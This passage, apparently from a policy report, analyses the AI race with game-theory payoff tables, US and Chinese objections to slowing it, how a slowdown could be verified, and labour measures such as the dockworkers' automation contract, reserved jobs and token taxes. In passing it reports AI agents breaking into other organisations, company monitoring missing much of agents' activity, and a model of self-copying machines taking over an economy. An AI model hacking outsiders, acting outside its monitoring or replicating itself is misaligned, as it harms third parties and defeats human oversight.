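If the other player slows, a player gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If the other player races, a player gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better in both cases, so both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and in July Axios used that term for the laboratories' position.

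The letter's signatories, however, fear a disaster that would hurt everyone. Suppose it would lower each player's payoff by 10, and its probability is 0.15 if one player races, 0.2 if both do, and zero if neither does. A lone racer's expected payoff is now 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, and the slower player's is 0 − 1.5 = −1.5, because the disaster would hurt both.

| A player's payoff, with the disaster | If the other slows | If the other races |
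|---|---|---|
| From slowing | 3 | −1.5 |
| From racing | 2.5 | −1 |

Mutual restraint is now stable, because abandoning it lowers a player's payoff from 3 to 2.5. But mutual racing is also stable, because slowing down alone lowers a player's payoff from −1 to −1.5. Both players can therefore fully understand the danger and still race if each doubts that the other will slow down.

The table shows how much trust they need. If a player thinks the other will slow with probability p, slowing is worth 3p − 1.5(1 − p) and racing is worth 2.5p − (1 − p). The two are equal when p is one half, so a player should slow only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

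Verification reduces how much a player must trust the other in order to slow down. Suppose a player who slows also watches the other and has some chance of catching it racing early enough to race too, leaving both with −1.

| Chance of catching a racer in time | What a secret racer can expect | Trust needed before slowing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5 | 50% |
| 25% | 1.6 | 21% |
| 50% | 0.75 | 10% |
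| 80% | −0.3 | 3% |

If a player has a 50% chance of catching a cheat, it can reasonably slow down even if it thinks the other will probably race. Good verification would also help players who don't believe in the disaster. In the original game, a secret racer would expect a payoff of 4 minus three times the chance of being caught, which is less than 3 once that chance exceeds one third.

The two-player game simplifies the real race, which includes several companies and at least two states. Each additional player is one more for the others to watch. Real players also move repeatedly, which probably helps, because they can slow a little, see whether the others follow, and then slow more.

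### Why Washington refused

Trump rejected the idea within days of Amodei's September essay. The New Indian Express reports that he called fear of AI a hoax and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. He returned to another reason in November: "whoever wins SI wins", as Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, quotes him. (SI is super intelligence.)

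Both beliefs change the payoffs. For a player who thinks the disaster is a hoax, the original table applies, and racing is always better. The other player may take the danger seriously, but it can predict this and will race too, because −1 is better than −1.5. One sceptic is therefore enough to make both players race. If the prize for racing alone is also 10 rather than 4, verification has to be far better. A secret racer would be deterred only if its chance of being caught exceeded 78 percent, the point at which its expected payoff falls below 3.

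The financial risk also makes a slowdown harder to agree on. Trump said he was open to reasonable rules, but not to ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". According to Axios, about 40 percent of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and a record third of the country's wealth is in those shares. If a slowdown cut their price by a quarter, the whole market would fall by about a tenth, a loss few presidents would accept to prevent a danger they doubted.

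Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, argued that AI attacks come from Chinese models and that the best protection is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. He overlooked the agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that had broken into other organisations that year. A lead over China would also not protect anyone from an accident at the leading company.

### Why Beijing refused

China objected mostly to who would gain from a slowdown. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, quotes the state-run Global Times, which described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The complaint has some basis. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei opposes any slowdown that would let China pull ahead, and he supports limits on selling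 it chips and chipmaking equipment. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as asking China to stay behind.

The New Indian Express criticises the same combination, using a model from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. In one of the model's four situations, the leading country pauses and the country behind sprints to overtake it. The country behind stops sprinting when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when its supply of chips shrinks. If that is right, Washington would gain more from sharing evidence of incidents with Beijing than from export controls. But the two policies can work together, since controls that widen America's lead also make it safer for America to slow down first.

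In 2025 Xi Jinping promoted a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in Shanghai, according to Liberal.gr's *Ο Σι Τζινπίνγκ θέλει η Κίνα να αποτελέσει «αντίβαρο»*. In July 2026 he warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices" and urged countries to use open-source models, The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports. His proposals would spread AI more widely, which is nearly the opposite of slowing it. Copies of open models would also make any later slowdown harder to enforce.

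### From the September channel to Shenzhen

In September Trump and Xi decided to create a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents, though its details were still open in mid-November, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide on Major* (2026) links to its report of 11 November that the two countries had launched a new AI dialogue. Such a channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway agent for an attack by the other, but it doesn't slow anybody's research.

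On 19 November Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen at the summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Xi said that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* reports that Trump told the summit his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Afterwards he said that both leaders wanted moderate safety rules and had agreed on some "joint guardrails".

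The only guardrail anyone described was one Bessent mentioned in a television interview the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

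One of Bessent's two formulations covers any military decision and the other covers only major actions, but neither defines involvement. An officer who approves 80 machine-chosen targets an hour, with 45 seconds for each, would presumably count as involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research organisation, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Seven weeks before the summit, the American defence secretary had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones.

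The understanding may still be useful as a first promise that is easy to keep. It is weak evidence that the two states could restrain a race, because Bessent said it had nothing to do with competition. He said in the same interview that America must stay ahead.

### What verifying a slowdown would take

Governments have usually banned what they could observe. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but not underground tests, which they couldn't reliably detect. The New Indian Express cites the treaty to argue against Amodei's proposed speed limit on AI self-improvement. Amodei bases his proposal on the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but they can't show whether an AI in a data centre is training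 its successor.

Verifying a slowdown would therefore require locating the chips and checking what they are used for. Declared chips are fairly easy to check by sampling. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1 percent of them for forbidden training. If each chip kept a tamper-proof record of its work, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one used for that training. Undeclared chips are harder to account for, because estimates of how many restricted chips reached China differ so widely that nobody has a reliable count.

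Training records would also miss much of what matters. Using an agent for AI research means running a model, just as using one to chase unpaid bills does, so an inspector would have to read the agent's work to tell which it was doing. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* requires such inspection for its preferred rule, a ceiling on risk that outside assessors enforce, such as 1 percent existential risk per company per month. A company that stayed just under that limit would run a risk of about 11 percent over a year (1 − 0.99¹²). AI Futures Project says the scheme needs more preparation than simpler limits and could be difficult to carry out well. The scheme also assumes that assessors can estimate such risks to within a percentage point, which nobody has shown they can do.

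Embedded evaluators are the main tool in use for checking what happens inside a company. Anthropic has begun working with some, but Mowshowitz says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. An evaluator who relied on a company's own monitoring would also miss any activity the monitoring missed. At OpenAI in July, that was perhaps as much as a quarter of its stronger agents' activity.

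Detecting cheating quickly matters as much as monitoring widely. If two developers agree to work at half their usual pace and one secretly doesn't, the cheat gains a month of progress on the other every two months. Evaluators who work at the company every day might notice within weeks. The reported agreements between the United States and China provide for messages and meetings but no inspections, so cheating could go undetected for much longer. With present tools, a slowdown among American companies looks verifiable enough to try, but one that included China would have to rely mostly on trust, which is scarce between the two countries.

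### Whether the leaders want protection from rivals

When Amodei asked everyone to slow down, Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry can restrain itself. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Amodei compares his evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

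The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes the stronger accusation that pacing would create a cartel, because only large companies could afford to comply. It reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years as an evaluator. If a law made contracts of that size normal, a company with $1 billion in yearly revenue would spend a fifth of it on evaluation. The article also objects that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, and its published reviews of both Anthropic and OpenAI have been critical.

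Amodei replies that Anthropic has tried to spare small companies. According to Lawfare, he points to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, whose requirements apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Start-ups say this doesn't free them from the burden. Anthropic also denies ever advocating a ban on open-weight models, according to Willison. The New Indian Express takes the accusation of regulatory capture seriously but also sees a weakness in it, because the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March and companies don't usually capture a government that is punishing them.

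The two leading companies don't need anyone's permission to slow down, as David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, has suggested, and both did so for a few weeks. But if they slowed for a year, Google, Meta, xAI and several Chinese developers could catch up, and the law might treat an agreement between the two as collusion. Sacks also thinks that liability for damage gives companies enough reason to be careful. It gives them some reason, but the OpenAI agents attacked outsiders rather than customers, so customers would not have punished the company by leaving, and no developer could pay for a catastrophe.

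The accusation fits some parts of the proposal much better than others. Audits with a high fixed cost hurt small companies most. A rule that slowed every developer by the same proportion would preserve the present ranking, which would suit the leader. A speed limit on only the most capable models would instead help developers further back, who could keep their full pace until they caught up. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model in research is a small, voluntary limit of this kind, and it gives up some of the company's lead.

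## Rules and contracts that keep work for people

Slower development would delay better agents, but employers would still decide whether to replace workers with the agents they already have. Unions and governments can try to influence that decision directly by forbidding machines to do certain work, restricting dismissals or taxing the machines. These measures are meant to keep people in jobs that agents could do.

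### The dockworkers' contract

In October 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), the dockworkers' union on the US East and Gulf coasts, stopped container shipping there for three days. Its members went back to work with a promise of higher pay but no agreement on automation. That agreement came in January 2025, shortly before a second strike deadline. Supply Chain Dive (2025) reports that members approved the contract with nearly 99 percent of the vote. It covers 24,000 container workers, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*, and expires on 30 September 2030.

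The ILA's *Master Contract* with the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which represents shipping lines and terminal operators, sets different rules for different kinds of port work.

| Work | What employers may not do | What they may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Whole terminals | Run them without any human interaction | Automate them partly, after negotiation |
| Cranes that unload ships | Operate them remotely | Keep an operator on the crane |
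| New cranes that stack containers in the yard | Take control of the containers' movement away from the operator | Let the operator work remotely, with software to help |
| Clerical work | Have automation or AI perform it | Give the clerks computers |

The clerical clause comes closest to banning office agents. Clerks use computers, but they must enter the information themselves and watch every container pass the gate in real time. An employer can therefore give clerks tools that assist them but can't replace them with an agent.

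An employer has to notify the union before buying most other new technology. Local negotiators then have 120 days to agree on staffing. If they fail, the dispute goes to a joint committee and then to an arbitrator, whose ruling is final. The union can delay a machine for about seven months, plus the hearings, but it cannot veto one that the contract allows.

The union can also demand an audit by an outsider whom both sides choose. A terminal that breaks the technology rules pays $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. From October 2026 a dockworker on the top rate earns $54 an hour, about $112,000 a year without overtime, so a terminal that eliminated more than 33 such jobs by breaking the rules would save more in wages than it paid in fines. The union can withhold its labour if a terminal refuses to acknowledge a violation, which is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

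Over the six years, the top hourly wage rises from $39 to $63. In return, the union accepted more of the yard cranes it had fought against. In December 2024 its executive vice president, Dennis Daggett, wrote that 95 percent of what these cranes do is fully automated, and called the employers' plans "job elimination" (Recycling Today, 2025). The contract lets ports add more of the cranes but requires at least one operator for each new one while a terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. Staffing for existing cranes stays the same. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* describes a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, where one worker can handle several cranes by video. The contract protects current members better than future ones, because ports could need fewer workers as they become more efficient, even if they protect existing jobs (Fortune,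 2025).

The union also regained its full royalties on shipping containers. In recent years employers had kept half of the royalties above a certain tonnage. The royalties date from 1960, when containers had begun to replace loose cargo and far fewer people were needed to load a ship. The union won a payment for every ton that arrived in a container. Employers now pay three such royalties, each $1 a ton, on containers that union members don't pack or unpack. Two of them top up wages and the third pays for health care. The dockworkers had no lasting say over whether ports used containers, but they have kept a share of the gains for more than sixty years. Their restrictions on machines have to be renegotiated every time a contract runs out.

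### What the port employers gave up

Port operators say American ports are falling behind more automated ones in Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore. The evidence that automation makes ports more productive is mixed. In 2018 McKinsey found that operating costs at automated ports had fallen by 15 to 35 percent, but that productivity had also fallen, by 7 to 15 percent. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental research body, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. Both studies predate today's AI, which may control port equipment better.

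If those findings still hold, the employers gave up some savings on labour but perhaps little speed. According to Labor Notes, they want automated equipment partly to blunt the effect of strikes, so they also gave up a way to weaken the union. The contract is therefore a fairly weak test of whether people could refuse a machine that was clearly better than they were.

Dockworkers also had advantages that most workers lack. Ships bound for Savannah can't unload in Rotterdam, and diverting them to the Pacific coast is slow and expensive. President-elect Trump publicly supported the union. And a single contract binds the main employers from Maine to Texas, so none can gain an advantage over the others by automating first. The contract even covers equipment that an employer sells. The buyer of a fleet of container trailers must promise to keep using union mechanics until 2030 and require the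 same promise from any later buyer. The ten wholesalers, each of which would have kept its clerks if the others had, needed a similar agreement that bound them all.

### Dismissal rules in California and China

Other rules control how an employer may dismiss people. A 2026 California measure is aimed at dismissals that AI decides alone. A ban of this kind still lets a manager decide to close the accounts department and buy AI agents to do its work. But it could protect workers from careless or unexplained dismissals if the manager has to do more than approve a list the software drew up.

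Chinese courts have dealt more directly with the replacement of workers by AI. China's Labour Contract Law lets an employer end a contract, with notice and severance pay, if a major change in objective circumstances has made the contract impossible to carry out and the two sides can't agree on new terms. Employers have argued that the arrival of AI is such a change. Courts have rejected this, reasoning that adopting AI is a business decision and that the company can't pass the whole cost on to the worker. In a Hangzhou case, the court also found that another post at much lower pay was not a reasonable alternative.

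These rulings make it more expensive to replace individual workers, but a company can still negotiate a departure, offer a comparable job or let a fixed-term contract run out. The same law also allows mass layoffs because of major technological innovation, once the company has consulted staff and reported to the authorities. Dismissal rules also don't help people who were never hired. If 10 percent of a company's clerks leave each year and agents take over their work, about two-thirds of the clerks will be gone in ten years without any dismissals. This matters particularly for young workers, the one group in American payroll data whose employment already shows a clear gap.

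### Bill Gates's reserved jobs

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates made a broader proposal in an August 2026 essay, which an Italian newspaper published at length as *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (2026). He thinks society should keep some work "Human Reserved", even where machines could do it. He compares this to a nature reserve, which people could develop but choose to leave alone.

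An abridged English version, *Guest essay*, gives two kinds of reason for keeping some work for people, one economic and one unrelated to employment. A 55-year-old who has spent his career in construction can't simply switch to working in a care home and be expected to find it fulfilling, so society might phase machines into his trade over years or decades. Gates also thinks a robot shouldn't tell a patient that she has an incurable disease, even though it could. In teaching and mental health care, he would let people use AI while remaining in charge.

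Some jobs would therefore be reserved permanently, and others only until the present workers had retired. In an interview for Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026), Gates suggested childcare and jury service as work that people are clearly better suited to do. He also said he could imagine reserving 40 percent of jobs at first "in a very extreme form" of the idea, but no more than that. Chebaro, a columnist for Arab News, treats the 40 percent figure as Gates' actual proposal and calls it bizarre, arguing that markets and competition don't work that way.

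Gates expects companies that don't automate to lose out to rivals and start-ups that do. But a law that forbade every childcare centre in a country to replace its staff would remove the competitive pressure among them to automate, much as the coastwide contract does among ports. Competition would then come from companies that broke the rule and from companies abroad. Gates lists both as problems he hasn't solved, along with who would choose the jobs to protect and by what criteria.

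He answers the charge of inefficiency by saying that a society made rich by AI could afford some inefficiency. If a household spends $40 of every $100 on services that the law reserves for people, and agents cut the price of everything else by three-quarters, the same purchases cost $55, of which $40 pays for human work. The household can easily afford its childminder if it still has an income. But even the most extreme reservation would leave out 60 percent of workers, who might have no income, and reserved jobs depend on customers who can pay.

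### Local services and work that crosses borders

Whether a reservation could survive foreign competition depends mostly on whether the work has to be done near the customer.

| Reserved work | Could someone abroad supply it? | Most likely way for the limit to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Childcare and nursing | Hardly ever | People buy a machine to use at home |
| Jury service | No | The government wants quicker, cheaper trials |
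| Unloading ships | Only if the cargo is diverted | The contract expires |
| Factory work | Yes, but customs can tax the goods | Imports, or factories moving abroad |
| Bookkeeping and telephone support | Yes, almost at once | Customers buy the service from abroad |

Suppose a country reserves bookkeeping for people, and its bookkeepers charge $60 for a job that foreign AI agents do for $15. If a fifth of the remaining customers switch each year, the bookkeepers will have only about a third of their customers after five years. The government could charge a duty of $45 on each imported job, but a ledger can be emailed across the border without customs seeing it.

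The government would do better to regulate the customer, by requiring every company that files a tax return to have a licensed person prepare its books, wherever that person works. This would protect bookkeepers in general, though some of the work might go to people in cheaper countries. It would also raise the costs of companies that compete abroad. If bookkeeping is 1 percent of a company's costs and foreign rivals get it for a quarter of the price, their total costs are only 0.75 percent lower, which most companies could survive. But if work reserved for people makes up 24 percent of costs, the same discount makes the rivals' total costs 18 percent lower, and many companies couldn't survive that.

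A country acting alone could therefore probably keep a few occupations that face foreign competition, or many local ones, for people for decades if voters were willing to pay. It could hardly keep most of its office work unless its main trading partners had similar rules. Job losses in unprotected occupations would also affect whether the rules lasted, because more people would want the protected jobs and fewer could afford the higher prices.

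### Taxes on tokens and robots

A tax doesn't require the government to decide which jobs to save. Gates wants to tax robots and AI tokens, partly because payroll tax already favours machines over workers. He adds that an American employer can usually deduct the whole cost of a robot at once. But wages are deductible too, so the payroll tax probably matters more.

The effect of a token tax depends on how cheap agents are. Suppose a clerk costs $60,000 a year and uses a tool that processes 100 million tokens, while an agent replacing her would process 2 billion. Tokens cost $5 per million before tax.

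| Tax per million tokens | Agent alone | Clerk with a tool |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $60,500 |
| $5 | $20,000 | $61,000 |
| $25 | $60,000 | $63,000 |

The tax falls mainly on agents because they process far more tokens than tools do. But a tax that doubled the price of tokens would still leave the agent far cheaper than the clerk. To save the clerk's job, the tax would have to be about $27 per million tokens, more than five times the price. If better software halved the number of tokens needed for the same work, the tax would have to more than double.

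Gates expects to slow the move away from human labour only a little, while raising money for retraining and a stronger safety net. These two aims conflict at high rates. At $5 per million, a million agents would bring in $10 billion a year. At $30, employers in this example would keep their clerks, and the government would collect money only from the tools.

The Next Web's *Bill Gates proposes ‘Human Reserved’ jobs and a tax on AI tokens* reports that when Gates suggested a robot tax in 2017, economists objected that it would tax productivity without protecting workers. A tax also discourages companies from making savings that can lower prices and create demand for work elsewhere. Gates replies that his critics overlook the value of work to individuals and society. He would also exempt purely beneficial uses, such as those that make medicine cheaper, but officials would then have to decide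 whether an agent that replaces a hospital's billing clerks qualifies.

Collecting the tax could be difficult as well. A few large providers could count the tokens they sell, but a company running an open-weight model on its own chips would have to report its own use. A company that bought finished work from abroad might use no taxable tokens. Legislators would also need to define a robot, which is hard because port cranes range from hand-operated to almost autonomous. The tax seems more promising as a way to share the gains, as the container royalty did, than to preserve jobs.

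### Keeping agents' markets apart

Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto have proposed limiting how AI agents trade, whatever jobs the agents do. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets where agents deal with one another. It defines the sandbox's permeability as how much events inside can affect the human economy outside, and vice versa. A completely sealed sandbox would be of no use to people.

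They also distinguish markets designed for a purpose from markets that emerge as more people use agents. Either kind can be more or less permeable. They expect the present course to lead to a highly permeable market that nobody designed. In the extreme case, agents would simply buy and sell in the ordinary economy.

One possible danger is contagion, in which a failure among agents spreads to the wider economy. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices, faster than people could react. Agents that negotiate supplies, wages and loans could cause something similar in ordinary business. One remedy is to give agents their own currency and control its exchange for real money. Suppose agents hold credits worth $10 billion and regulators let $50 million a day be changed into dollars. If the credits crashed, their owners could lose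 a great deal, but no more than $50 million a day could flow into the wider economy while people worked out what had happened.

No single actor can set the degree of separation, because it depends on everyone's choices. If nine wholesalers keep their agents inside the sandbox and the tenth lets its agent pay suppliers directly from the company's bank account, the tenth gets its goods sooner. Its suppliers' agents are then connected to the ordinary economy too, and the other nine have a reason to follow. Tomašev and colleagues call this a collective action problem and think deliberate separation is hard because coordination is difficult. The port employers overcame a similar problem by signing one contract, but they were a small group facing a union that could shut them all down. Companies that use agents have no such opponent, so a government, or the banks that handle the money, would probably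 have to impose the boundary.

Keeping AI agents in a sandbox would not by itself protect jobs, because an agent inside it could still do a clerk's work if the employer could use the results. To protect jobs, the boundary would have to let some results through and block others, for instance by admitting scientific discoveries but not routine bookkeeping, which would be another way of reserving occupations for people.

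The boundary might also have to limit the resources that flow in. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some machines copy themselves unusually fast, and buyers can't reliably tell them from the rest. These machines take over, until the whole economy consists of AI producing AI and people consume nothing. The model is deliberately stark, but it shows that a market may fail to keep machines working for people even when everyone trades freely. Limiting the electricity and chips that agents in these markets could buy would guard against this more directly than a separate currency would.

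### Whether a protected job gives its holder a say

Laws that reserve jobs for people can preserve some of the influence people have when their work is needed. If the law forbids machines to care for children, a strike by childminders still closes the nurseries, even if machines could do the work well. But the government could suspend the law during the strike, so the childminders' leverage would depend on political support in a way that it would not if machines were unable to replace them.

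Protected jobs also differ in how much control over technology they give workers. The dockworkers' contract gives more than most. Its members hear about a machine before the employer buys it, they can challenge its staffing, and some of the clerks can inspect the terminal software's records to see who changed what. But their control is limited to the port and does not extend to what crane makers or AI companies develop next. A country could reserve 40 percent of its jobs, mostly in care, teaching and building, and still leave the course of AI to a few laboratories.

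Which jobs people keep therefore matters more for control over technology than how many they keep. A few thousand people whose approval was required for AI research results, court judgments or the release of new models might preserve more control than millions of people in protected jobs elsewhere, but only if they had time to examine what they were approving and the right to refuse it.

Reserving work for people could also make it easier to go back to working without agents. A port that still employs clerks has people who know how to run it without agents and can teach others. Permanent reservations would preserve that knowledge. Temporary ones, which protect workers until they retire, would be easier to pass and kinder than immediate replacement, but the last protected workers would take the knowledge with them when they left.
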